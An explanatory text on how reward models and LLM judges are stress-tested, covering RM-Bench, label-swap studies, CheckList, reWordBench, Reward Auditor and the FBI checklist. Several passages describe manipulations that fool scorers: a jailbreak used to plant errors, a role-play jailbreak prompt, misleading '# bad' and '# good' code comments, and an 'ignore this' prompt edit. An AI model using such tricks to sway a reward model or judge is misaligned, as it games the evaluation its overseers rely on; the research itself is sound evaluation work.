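Only part of this problem affects reward models. A translation system chooses between given sentences in the test but writes its own in use, whereas a reward model ranks given texts in both cases. But the texts a reward model scores in use come from the policy, so its test pairs should resemble the policy's responses and contain the kinds of mistakes the policy makes. If no policy makes a particular error, a reward model that misjudges it does little harm. A reward model that catches crude errors may still miss the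 subtle ones in a good policy's responses.

The policy's writing also changes during reinforcement learning, so pairs that resemble it at first may not by the end. Vamvas and Sennrich still recommend human-written pairs for testing how a model handles unusual text. Reward models should also be tested this way, because a large best-of-N sample will contain some unusual responses.

### How RM-Bench puts errors into responses

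Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test whether reward models detect small errors and whether style affects their scores. Many earlier benchmarks paired a response from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by identifying the strong model's style. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses in RM-Bench, both correct and incorrect.

RM-Bench opens with a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, which says that it illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but one reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong sentence also ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66.

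The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in four domains, and the wrong responses come about differently in each:

- Chat (129 prompts): GPT-4o answered a factual question. The researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it not to do, to make it insert factual errors into its answer. People checked that the original was correct and that the error was really there.
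- Math (529) and code (228): GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution. They identified these with known answers for math and with automatic tests for code.
- Safety (441): For harmless requests that sound alarming, the wrong response is a refusal, which GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be overcautious. For dangerous requests, the right response is a refusal, and a different model without safety training wrote the harmful answer.

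Only the chat pairs resemble BLiMP's minimal pairs. Two separate attempts at a math problem can differ in method, layout and wording as well as in the final answer. But the mistakes in these attempts are ones a language model made by itself, as Vamvas and Sennrich recommend.

Even in chat, inserting an error also changed the length of responses. The detailed plain-text responses average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, so a reward model that favors length would tend to lose points in comparisons that are supposed to match in style.

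### Three styles and nine comparisons

Each response exists in three styles. The original is the detailed Markdown version, since GPT-4o normally writes long answers in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version and summarized that text to make a concise one. Testers can therefore change a response's style step by step.

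With three right and three wrong versions, each prompt gives nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues sort them into three groups and calculate accuracy for each:

- Easy: the right response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

Suppose a reward model gives the right response 1, 2 and 3 points in the concise, plain-text and Markdown styles, and the wrong response 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 points.

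| | Wrong, concise (0.5) | Wrong, plain text (1.5) | Wrong, Markdown (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise (1) | Normal: win | Hard: loss | Hard: loss |
| Right, plain text (2) | Easy: win | Normal: win | Hard: loss |
| Right, Markdown (3) | Easy: win | Easy: win | Normal: win |

This reward model scores 100% on easy, 100% on normal and 0% on hard, because it always adds half a point for correctness but a full point for each step up in style. It would score 100% on a benchmark that matched the style of the two responses.

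As with crossed prompts and responses, a perfect score doesn't rule out a bias. If the right response scored 3, 4 and 5 instead, the reward model would get all nine comparisons right, even though each step in style would still add a point.

A reward model that scored responses only on style would get 100% on easy and 0% on hard if it rated elaborate responses higher, and the reverse if it rated plain ones higher. Its easy and hard scores would average 50% either way. The hard score is therefore difficult to interpret without the easy score.

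### The 2024 results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table gives four of their top 20, with accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

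The Skywork model had the best average score but did slightly worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. Its hard scores were 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models act more like models of style preference. They also found a moderate correlation between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies.

SOLAR is the exception, with the highest hard score in the top 20 and by far the lowest easy score, so it seems to have had a slight bias towards plainer responses. Ranking the models by hard score alone would put it first, even though it was worse than the Skywork model at detecting errors when the styles matched.

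### Results from 2026

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove the style preference by changing how much each training pair counts. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 preference pairs, then sampled many slightly altered versions of its weights. If the versions that fit a training pair better also did better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, making that pair count more in training should improve the hard score.

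They made this estimate for every training pair, separately for easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then calculated the weights that should make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, and retrained it from scratch. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, so the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those pairs. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

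| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, before | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| All domains, after | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Chat, before | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| Chat, after | 65.5 | 74.3 | 65.9 |
| Code, before | 73.0 | 52.2 | 29.1 |
| Code, after | 73.2 | 52.9 | 29.4 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming, before | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming, after | 52.2 | 75.4 | 89.1 |

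The hard score rose by 14.2 points and the easy score fell by 14.0, leaving the overall average almost unchanged. The retrained model relies less on style but is no better at finding errors. In chat, the easy and hard scores are now about equal, as they should be if a model has no general preference for elaborate responses. In code, the reward model could barely distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones even when the styles matched, and the new weights didn't help.

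The last two rows show where the change hurt performance. The wrong response to a harmless request is a refusal, and refusals are usually short, so a reward model that has learned to penalize length will tend to favor them. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment.

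They calculated the weights from RM-Bench and then tested on it, so the gain on hard comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks, much like BERT's perfect score on HANS after training on HANS-like pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which they did not use to calculate the weights, fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. A version with separate targets for each domain raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points.

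Other methods have the same trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier methods consistently raised hard scores and lowered easy ones. *SteerRM* (2026), which suppresses internal features linked to formatting without retraining, raised the hard score by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. A lower easy score doesn't necessarily mean that a method damaged the model. A model that can't find the error still gets easy comparisons right if it scores elaborate responses higher, and it should lose those correct answers when that preference is removed.

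*RightDiff* trains a language model to compare two responses in writing before choosing one. The model lists their differences and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, checks both responses against them and names a winner. Training rewards the model only if the winner is correct, and gives a larger reward if its differences and criteria match a verified list.

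The version with 8 billion parameters averages 76.1% on RM-Bench, with 92.4% in safety, 75.9% in math, 73.1% in chat and 63.2% in code. That is six points above the best average in the 2024 table, and the paper lists GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at 72.5%. But a high average doesn't show that a model resists the influence of style. The reward model in the worked example averages 67% even though it gets every hard comparison wrong, and a model could reach 76% by improving on the easy and normal ones.

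The 2024 hard scores should no longer be taken as typical of reward models. According to Wang and colleagues, reward models that another team trained on 26 million curated preference pairs show the best resistance to length and formatting on RM-Bench so far.

### A long response cannot change in one respect only

In BLiMP, changing "annoy" to "annoys" leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Summarizing a long answer changes much more of the text. RM-Bench's correct chat responses average 351 tokens in detailed plain text and 40 in the concise style. Cutting almost nine tenths of the text surely removes some information that a user would want.

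Suppose someone asks how vaccines work. One response is a correct two-sentence summary. The other is a full page that explains the subject well but gives the wrong year for the first smallpox vaccine. RM-Bench counts the summary as better because it contains no error. Many users would prefer the page, and a reward model that matched their preference would get a hard comparison wrong. That error would look the same as one from a reward model that simply favors long answers.

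GPT-4o can also leave out the error when it shortens the page. If the wrong year disappears, the concise "wrong" response is correct, so the comparison has no right answer.

Removing Markdown should be safer, since GPT-4o was told to leave the content alone. The responses became only moderately shorter in chat and code, but in safety the correct responses went from 385 tokens to 172. Deleting asterisks and heading marks probably wouldn't shorten them that much, so GPT-4o may also have cut some content.

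The nine comparisons are therefore not equally informative. Comparing a plain-text response with a Markdown one comes closest to changing only the style, at least in chat and code. The other two hard comparisons involve a summary, so their responses differ in completeness as well as style. The hard score averages all three.

*BiasReducer* (2026) uses human choices instead of rewrites. From a large collection of votes on chatbot responses, it selects pairs in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response. The voters saw the longer response's extra content and still didn't choose it, so there is no need to assume that the content was worthless. But a reward model that always preferred the shorter and plainer response would do well on these pairs, so they need a matching set in which people chose the longer or more heavily formatted one.

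### Changing only a label

Some researchers avoid rewriting the responses. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) left both responses unchanged and added a sentence about each. For example, they told an LLM judge that "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and that Response 2 dated from 1950. Then they swapped the labels and asked again. Other labels attributed a response to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

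The study used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose one response from each pair and gave a brief reason. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it was labeled 2025 and in 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

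Both judges also preferred responses labeled as human to the same responses labeled as coming from a language model. The shifts were 4 to 6 points on ELI5. On the stories, they were 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. The label "expert" shifted GPT-4o's preferences more than "human" did. None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label.

Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but they calculate it as a difference between two selection rates, so opposite changes cancel out. If swapping the labels moved 20 verdicts towards the newer label and 5 away from it, 25 verdicts would have changed, but the reported shift would be 15. The published numbers can therefore understate how often a label mattered. Small shifts are also weak evidence, since a 4-point shift is a net change of four verdicts in 100.

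In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the design to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives results for the stories. A shift is positive if the judge favored the 2025 label or the "educated" label, and "mentioned" is the percentage of explanations that referred to the label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
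|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

The date label affected Claude 3 Haiku's judgments more than anything in the stories did. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect on any judge, with shifts of at most 8 points. Judges may be less sensitive to these labels because developers train language models to avoid such discrimination, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

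The judges sometimes mentioned the labels more often than the titles suggest. On ELI5, Qwen3 mentioned the education label in 76% of its explanations and Gemma in 58%. Qwen3 also mentioned the ethnicity label in 46%, although that label barely changed its verdicts. Whether an explanation mentions a label is therefore not evidence of whether the label influenced the verdict. Changing the label and comparing the verdicts is far more reliable than reading the explanations.

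It can be reasonable for a judge to use a label. A medical answer dated 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert label is some evidence of accuracy when the judge can't check the facts. Using labels is much harder to justify for short stories, yet the average shift across all labels and judges was larger there than on ELI5 (about 23 points against 18). All six judges are old by now. The later paper adds new judges and labels, but its GPT-4o date results are the same as the earlier paper's, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

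The design works well for open-ended tasks, because both stories stay the same and only the label moves. But it can only test features that a tester can attach from outside, and a reward model's input usually doesn't include information about the author or the date. The features that matter most for reward models, length, formatting and tone, are part of the response itself, so researchers still have to rewrite the response to test them.

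## CheckList, from sentiment classifiers to reward models

Each of the tests described so far starts from one suspected weakness or one kind of edit. A developer checking whether a model is ready for use needs many such tests and has to decide which to write. CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) is a method for planning them. Researchers have since applied its test types to systems that score free text, including reward models, for which the right result is harder to determine.

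### A grid of capabilities and test types

The tester draws up a grid. Each row is a capability the task requires, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with and expect testers to add their own. The columns are three test types. For a classifier that sorts tweets about airlines into positive, negative and neutral, they look like this:

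- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. "I didn't love the food" is negative.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged. If someone tweets that they want JetBlue to be the first airline to fly to Cuba, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" shouldn't change the sentiment.
- A directional test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make it more positive.

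Google's commercial sentiment system failed 76.4% of the cases in the first test, 20.8% in the second and 34.6% in the third.

CheckList's software lets a tester create many cases with little effort. For example, the tester can turn "I didn't love the food" into a template with gaps for the negation, the verb and the noun, and the software fills the gaps with every combination of words from three lists. The tester can also use RoBERTa to generate candidate words for the lists.

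Ribeiro and colleagues also allow some tolerance, because a classifier's probabilities shift a little after almost any edit. An invariance case fails only if the predicted label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1. A directional case fails only if the sentiment moves the wrong way by more than 0.1.

### Failure rates in 2020

They tested three commercial systems, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table gives failure rates in percent.

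| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Functionality: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Invariance: change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
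| Invariance: add a random link or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The researchers published the tests with high failure rates, so the table isn't a fair sample of how often the systems went wrong, and all five systems are long out of date. The table still shows that a high average can hide a specific weakness. BERT was right on 91.5% of ordinary film-review sentences that contain a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the test cases in which the negation comes at the end.

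The second task was to decide whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate on the standard test set, better than people do. But BERT failed 98.0% of cases like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", and RoBERTa failed 34.4%.

RoBERTa's mistakes on passive sentences suggest that it judged whether two questions were duplicates by whether the names came in the same order. It failed on 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which it treated as different questions, and on 100% of pairs like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", which it treated as the same question. But that can't be RoBERTa's whole rule, because it also called "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" duplicates.

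### Does the grid help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with some NLP experience and gave each two hours to find faults in the BERT question matcher. A third got no further help, a third got short descriptions of the capabilities, and a third got the descriptions and the template software. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table gives averages per person.

| | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
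|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list of capabilities. The templates produced about 40 times as many cases per test but raised the number of faults found only from 5.5 to 6.2, a small difference with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, which could have inflated the counts, but a rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical totals.

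The researchers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial systems. The team already had its own tests for negation and other known problems. It thought of about 30 new tests, had time to run about 20, and found many faults it hadn't known about.

### Expected relations instead of known answers

Of the three test types, only the minimum functionality test needs a correct answer for every case. Ribeiro and colleagues ran the other two on unlabeled tweets, since a tester can know that a tweet should get the same sentiment whether it mentions "Cuba" or "Canada" without knowing what that sentiment is.

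They took this idea from metamorphic testing, a method software engineers have used since 1998. It deals with programs whose correct output nobody can easily determine, which engineers call the oracle problem. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule of this form:

if Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) holds, then Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)) should hold

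Here f is the program, x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the expected relation between the outputs. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two outputs should be the same. When Cho and colleagues applied this rule to an NLI example, GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for the paraphrase. We can tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing the correct label.

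The method can't catch a model that makes the same mistake twice. If GPT-4 had answered "entailment" both times, it would have passed.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on three language models, in about 560,000 tests. On average, the models violated the expected relation in 18% of tests, but the rate ranged from 0 to 80% depending on the relation. The researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that a large share were false alarms. For instance, an automatic paraphrase sometimes changes the meaning, so the outputs *should* differ.

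Free-text answers caused another difficulty, because two correct answers to a question rarely match word for word. Cho and colleagues therefore used a small language model to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. They chose cut-offs of at least 0.8 for "the same" and at most 0.4 for "different".

### Testing metrics that score generated text

Before reward models, researchers scored generated text with automatic metrics. BLEU, the best known, counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference written by a person. BLEURT is closer to a reward model because it is a BERT model trained on human ratings. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) applied CheckList to 25 such metrics. They wrote 34 edit templates for translation, summarization, dialogue, image captions and two other tasks. Most of the edits damage one quality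 of a text, such as its fluency or accuracy.

One edit changes "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". CheckList's sentiment tests used name changes to test invariance, but this change makes the sentence false, so the score should fall. The same edit can therefore have different expected results depending on what the output is supposed to measure. A tester who reused the sentiment test on a metric or a reward model would count a correct drop in score as a failure.

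With a continuous score, the tester also has to say how *far* it should fall. Sai and colleagues got this number from people. They showed each template to 15 computer science graduates, who rated from 0 to 10 how much the edit alters a sentence. For a metric f, an original text p and its edited version p̂, they then calculated:

s = (h(p̂) − h(p)) − (f(p̂) − f(p))

The human score h and the metric's score f both run from 0 to 1. Suppose people give the changed name a penalty of 8 out of 10, and a metric's score falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The human score changes by −0.80 and the metric's by −0.05, so s is −0.75, which means the metric's score fell far too little. If the edit only replaces a word with a synonym and people give it no penalty, but the metric's score falls by 0.30, s is +0.30, which means the metric's score fell too much.

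BLEURT and two other metrics built on BERT-like models, BERTScore and MoverScore, were among the metrics that agreed best with human ratings of ordinary system output. But their scores changed far too little when an edit to a translation added a negation or changed a name or a number. They differed on other edits, such as jumbled word order, which BLEURT and MoverScore penalized but BERTScore didn't. In dialogue, none of the metrics lowered the score enough when the reply was replaced with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", which people penalized heavily because it would fit almost any conversation.

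The comparison has two weaknesses. People assigned one penalty per template rather than one per sentence, so the expected drop for leaving out a phrase is the same whether the text loses a minor detail or its main point. Metrics also use the range from 0 to 1 differently. A metric that scores nearly every text between 0.85 and 0.95 can't fall by 0.80, so it would look insensitive even if it always scored the damaged text lower. This second problem is worse for reward models, because their scores have no fixed range.

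### reWordBench

A tester can avoid the problem of scale by checking only which of two responses scores higher. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) did this with 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench items. They point out that putting a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so a slightly lower score could be justified. But if both responses get quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

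The edits fall into three groups. Controlled edits use fixed templates to add, for example, quotation marks or a random web link. Naturalistic edits imitate noise in real text, including typos, paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. The third group targets particular subjects, such as Python code, math, and safety.

Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven give each response a score, and three are language models trained to choose between two responses. The table shows percent accuracy before and after some of the edits for two models that score responses and one that chooses between them.

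| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (math) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Other response's code added at the end | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |
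| Comments "# bad" on correct code, "# good" on wrong code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Jailbreak prompt about Machiavelli (safety) | 91 → 90 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 |

The misleading comments caused the largest drop, lowering the score of a small reward model with 3 billion parameters from 96% to 10%. The Machiavelli prompt, which tells the model to play a character who never refuses, lowered the score of another of the language models from 91% to 8%.

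Accuracy this far below 50% means that a model is consistently choosing the wrong response, as BERT did on HANS. In the test with misleading comments, it is fairly clear that the difference between the two responses' comments was the cause, because the Skywork reward model stayed at 93% when the researchers put "# bad" on every line of *both* responses. The cause is less clear in another test, where Wu and colleagues encoded prompts by moving each letter two places along the alphabet and one reward model fell from 92% to 19%. A model that can't decode the prompt might be expected to do about as well as one given no prompt, which is usually better than guessing.

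Swapping the answer formats exposed an artifact in RewardBench's math items. The correct response always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model can therefore get these items right from the format alone. The Skywork reward model lost 22 points after the swap, so it had relied on the format to some extent, while InternLM2 apparently hadn't.

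The scoring reward model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits.

The change in accuracy is a net figure, like the shifts in the studies that swapped labels on responses, so it can understate how many choices an edit changed. Some models improved. One went from 71% to 83% when the researchers added strings of empty phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompt and both responses, although this edit should not make a sound reward model more accurate.

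### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model more stable. They trained it on responses that people had rated, and had a language model paraphrase each one. For a prompt x, a response y with rating s, and its paraphrase ỹ, the loss was:

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

The first term penalizes deviation from the human rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the model's scores for the original and the paraphrase. With α = 10, the second term is weighted heavily. If the human rating is 4.0 and the model scores the original 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.5, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.90.

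The table gives accuracy in percent on the original RewardBench items and on the edited ones, averaged over all the edits that apply.

| Category | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The drop shrank in every category, and not only for paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the average drop from all other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Oddly, the drop from paraphrases hardly changed there (6.6 to 6.4). This suggests that the extra term makes scores less sensitive to changes of wording in general, although the experiment doesn't show how.

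A smaller drop can come from a lower starting score, so it isn't always an improvement. On Chat Hard, the new model scores 4.2 points lower on the original items and 3.6 points higher on the edited ones, so about half of the reduction in the drop comes from lower accuracy on the original items. In safety, the new model is worse on both, which Wu and colleagues suspect is because their training data has no safety examples. In the other three categories, accuracy on edited items rose, which is the stronger evidence that the method works.

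They also included the control that was missing from Crome, another reward model trained on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra examples, each with the rating of the original. That model dropped 12.9 points on Chat Hard, compared with 16.6 for ordinary training and 8.7 for the model with the extra term. More data therefore explains some of the gain in stability but not all of it.

### From accuracy drops to significance tests

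Ranking doesn't reflect the size of the gap between scores. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, and after an edit it gives them 1.0 and 0.9. The ranking is the same, but under the Bradley-Terry model the probability that the chosen response wins has fallen from 0.82 to 0.52. A small drop in accuracy can also be due to chance if the test set is small.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore replace accuracy with this probability, which they call the model's confidence. They calculate it for each pair before and after an edit and subtract the second value from the first. From these differences they get two numbers:

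effect size = mean difference / standard deviation of the differences

t = effect size × √N

N is the number of pairs. The effect size measures how large the loss is compared with its variation from pair to pair, and t measures how strong the evidence is that there is any average loss.

They use a permutation test to turn t into a p-value. If an edit had no systematic effect, a loss of 0.1 on a pair would be just as likely as a gain of 0.1. A program can therefore flip the signs of the differences at random, recalculate t, and repeat this many times. If 4 of 999 random versions give a t at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

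A reward model fails only if the loss is both statistically significant and larger than a margin the tester chooses. The margin is necessary because, with enough pairs, any loss becomes statistically significant. With 10,000 pairs, for example, an effect size of 0.03 gives a t of 3. Zang and colleagues offer no standard value for the margin. They adjust for the number of tests, since about one in twenty would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no edit had any effect.

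They tested 26 reward models by making ten kinds of edits to pairs from RM-Bench. Five edits change the prompt, for example by adding typos or a random link. The other five change the responses by replacing words with synonyms, making the text longer, adding Markdown, translating it, or translating it and adding Markdown. On the chat pairs, only four of the 26 models showed no significant loss from any edit. Translation caused a significant loss in 22 models, synonyms in 20, and longer responses in only four. The largest effect was 0.906, for SOLAR when Markdown was added to the responses. SOLAR had the best hard score in RM-Bench's top 20, so a good result on one style test evidently doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

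Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are stable in math and code but fragile in chat and safety, where judgments are more subjective. The code results may have a simpler explanation. Reward models have often done little better than guessing on RM-Bench's code pairs, and when a model's confidence is already close to 50%, it has little room to fall.

The test also detects only drops in confidence. Adding Markdown raised the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B considerably (an effect size of −0.489), and the model still passed, even though an edit that doesn't matter shouldn't raise confidence either.

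### Which edits are neutral?

Significance tests can show that a score changed, but not that it should have stayed the same. That depends on whether a user would care about the edit, and many edits in these studies are less neutral than they look.

Edits to the prompt are usually the safest. Adding a random username after a question or an extra space before a comma doesn't change what the person wants to know. One exception is a reWordBench edit in which the prompt begins with the text of the chosen response, tells the model to ignore it, and then gives the actual request. One reward model fell from 87% to 44% on this edit. The model may have misread the prompt, but a person who has just said to ignore "Dolphin and shark" might also not want that as the answer.

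Translation is the least neutral edit to a response. Someone who asks a question in English normally wants an answer in English, so it is reasonable for a reward model to score a translated answer lower. If both responses are in the wrong language, the more accurate one should still score higher, but some loss of confidence is reasonable because the difference matters less to a reader who can't understand either. The same goes for shortening all the variable names in a program, which leaves it working but hard to read.

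RM-Bench's chat pairs sometimes differ by a single word, such as "superposition" and "entanglement" in the Schrödinger's cat example. If a program replaces those words with loose synonyms, it may blur the only difference between the responses, and a careful grader would become less confident too. This could explain some of the loss that Zang and colleagues attribute to shallow word matching.

Making the same edit to both responses can still damage one more than the other. One RewardBench prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." and the rejected one is a full sentence naming sharks, whales and dolphins. One reWordBench edit deletes a random word from each response. Two times out of three, this leaves the chosen response with only one animal, so it no longer answers the question. The rejected response still names two animals if any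 one of them is deleted.

Other edits clearly affect quality, but the correct ranking is still known. Working code with "# bad" after every line is worse than the same code without the comments, but it should still score higher than code that doesn't work. The tests with misleading comments are therefore fair, as long as nobody reads them as evidence about small changes in style.

A tester could settle many of these doubts by showing people the edited pairs and asking which response they now prefer. If people change their preference on 5% of the pairs, a reward model that does the same on 5% may be doing nothing wrong. Sai and colleagues collected such human judgments for each type of edit, although not for each text. Wu and colleagues checked a few of their paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable, but they had no figure for human accuracy on the edited pairs to compare with the models'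 8-to-16-point losses.

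## Checklists for LLM judges

An LLM judge works from written instructions, so a tester can read what it should assess before deciding how an edit should affect its score. Researchers have built several checklists for judges on this basis, using the same kinds of simple cases, neutral edits and directional edits as CheckList. At first people chose what to test and checked the results, but by 2026 a language model could do both.

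### Twenty-two kinds of error

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, began with 500 prompts covering long-form writing, factual questions, instruction following and reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo answered each prompt and then made copies of its answers, each with one of 22 kinds of error the researchers had listed. One kind replaces one name with another, such as "Poland" with "London". Another keeps the correct working of a math solution but gives the wrong final answer.

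Seventeen graduate students compared the copies with the originals and accepted a copy only if the error deserved a lower score, which left 1,884 damaged answers. Another 516 edits should not change the score. The students found some of these among the copies they had checked. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote others by paraphrasing the originals, and people checked only a sample of the paraphrases. The 2,400 cases form a benchmark called FBI.

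The judges worked in the three setups that Zheng and colleagues had described, and what counted as a missed error depended on the setup:

- Single answer: The judge misses an error if the edited answer doesn't score lower than the original.
- Pairwise: The judge sees both orders and may call a tie. It misses an error unless it picks the original both times.
- With a reference: The original serves as the reference. The judge misses an error if it gives the edited answer a perfect score.

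The table gives the percentage of errors that GPT-4 Turbo missed in nine of the 22 categories. The pairwise prompt specified which quality to assess.

| Error | Single answer | Pairwise | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent passage | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Misspelled words | 80 | 89 | 14 |
| Events or steps in the wrong order | 75 | 100 | 66 |
| Wrong name | 51 | 31 | 9 |
| Important fact left out | 64 | 93 | 52 |
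| Does less than the prompt asks | 43 | 43 | 32 |
| Unjustified assumption added | 85 | 98 | 62 |
| Wrong calculation | 23 | 27 | 4 |
| Correct working, wrong final answer | 44 | 23 | 1 |

GPT-4 Turbo often failed to detect missing facts even when it had the original answer for comparison, possibly because everything left in the answer was still true.

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that even the best judges missed more than half of the errors on average. But in their own counts, GPT-4 Turbo with its best prompts missed about 48% of all errors in single-answer and pairwise judging, and 21% when given a reference answer.

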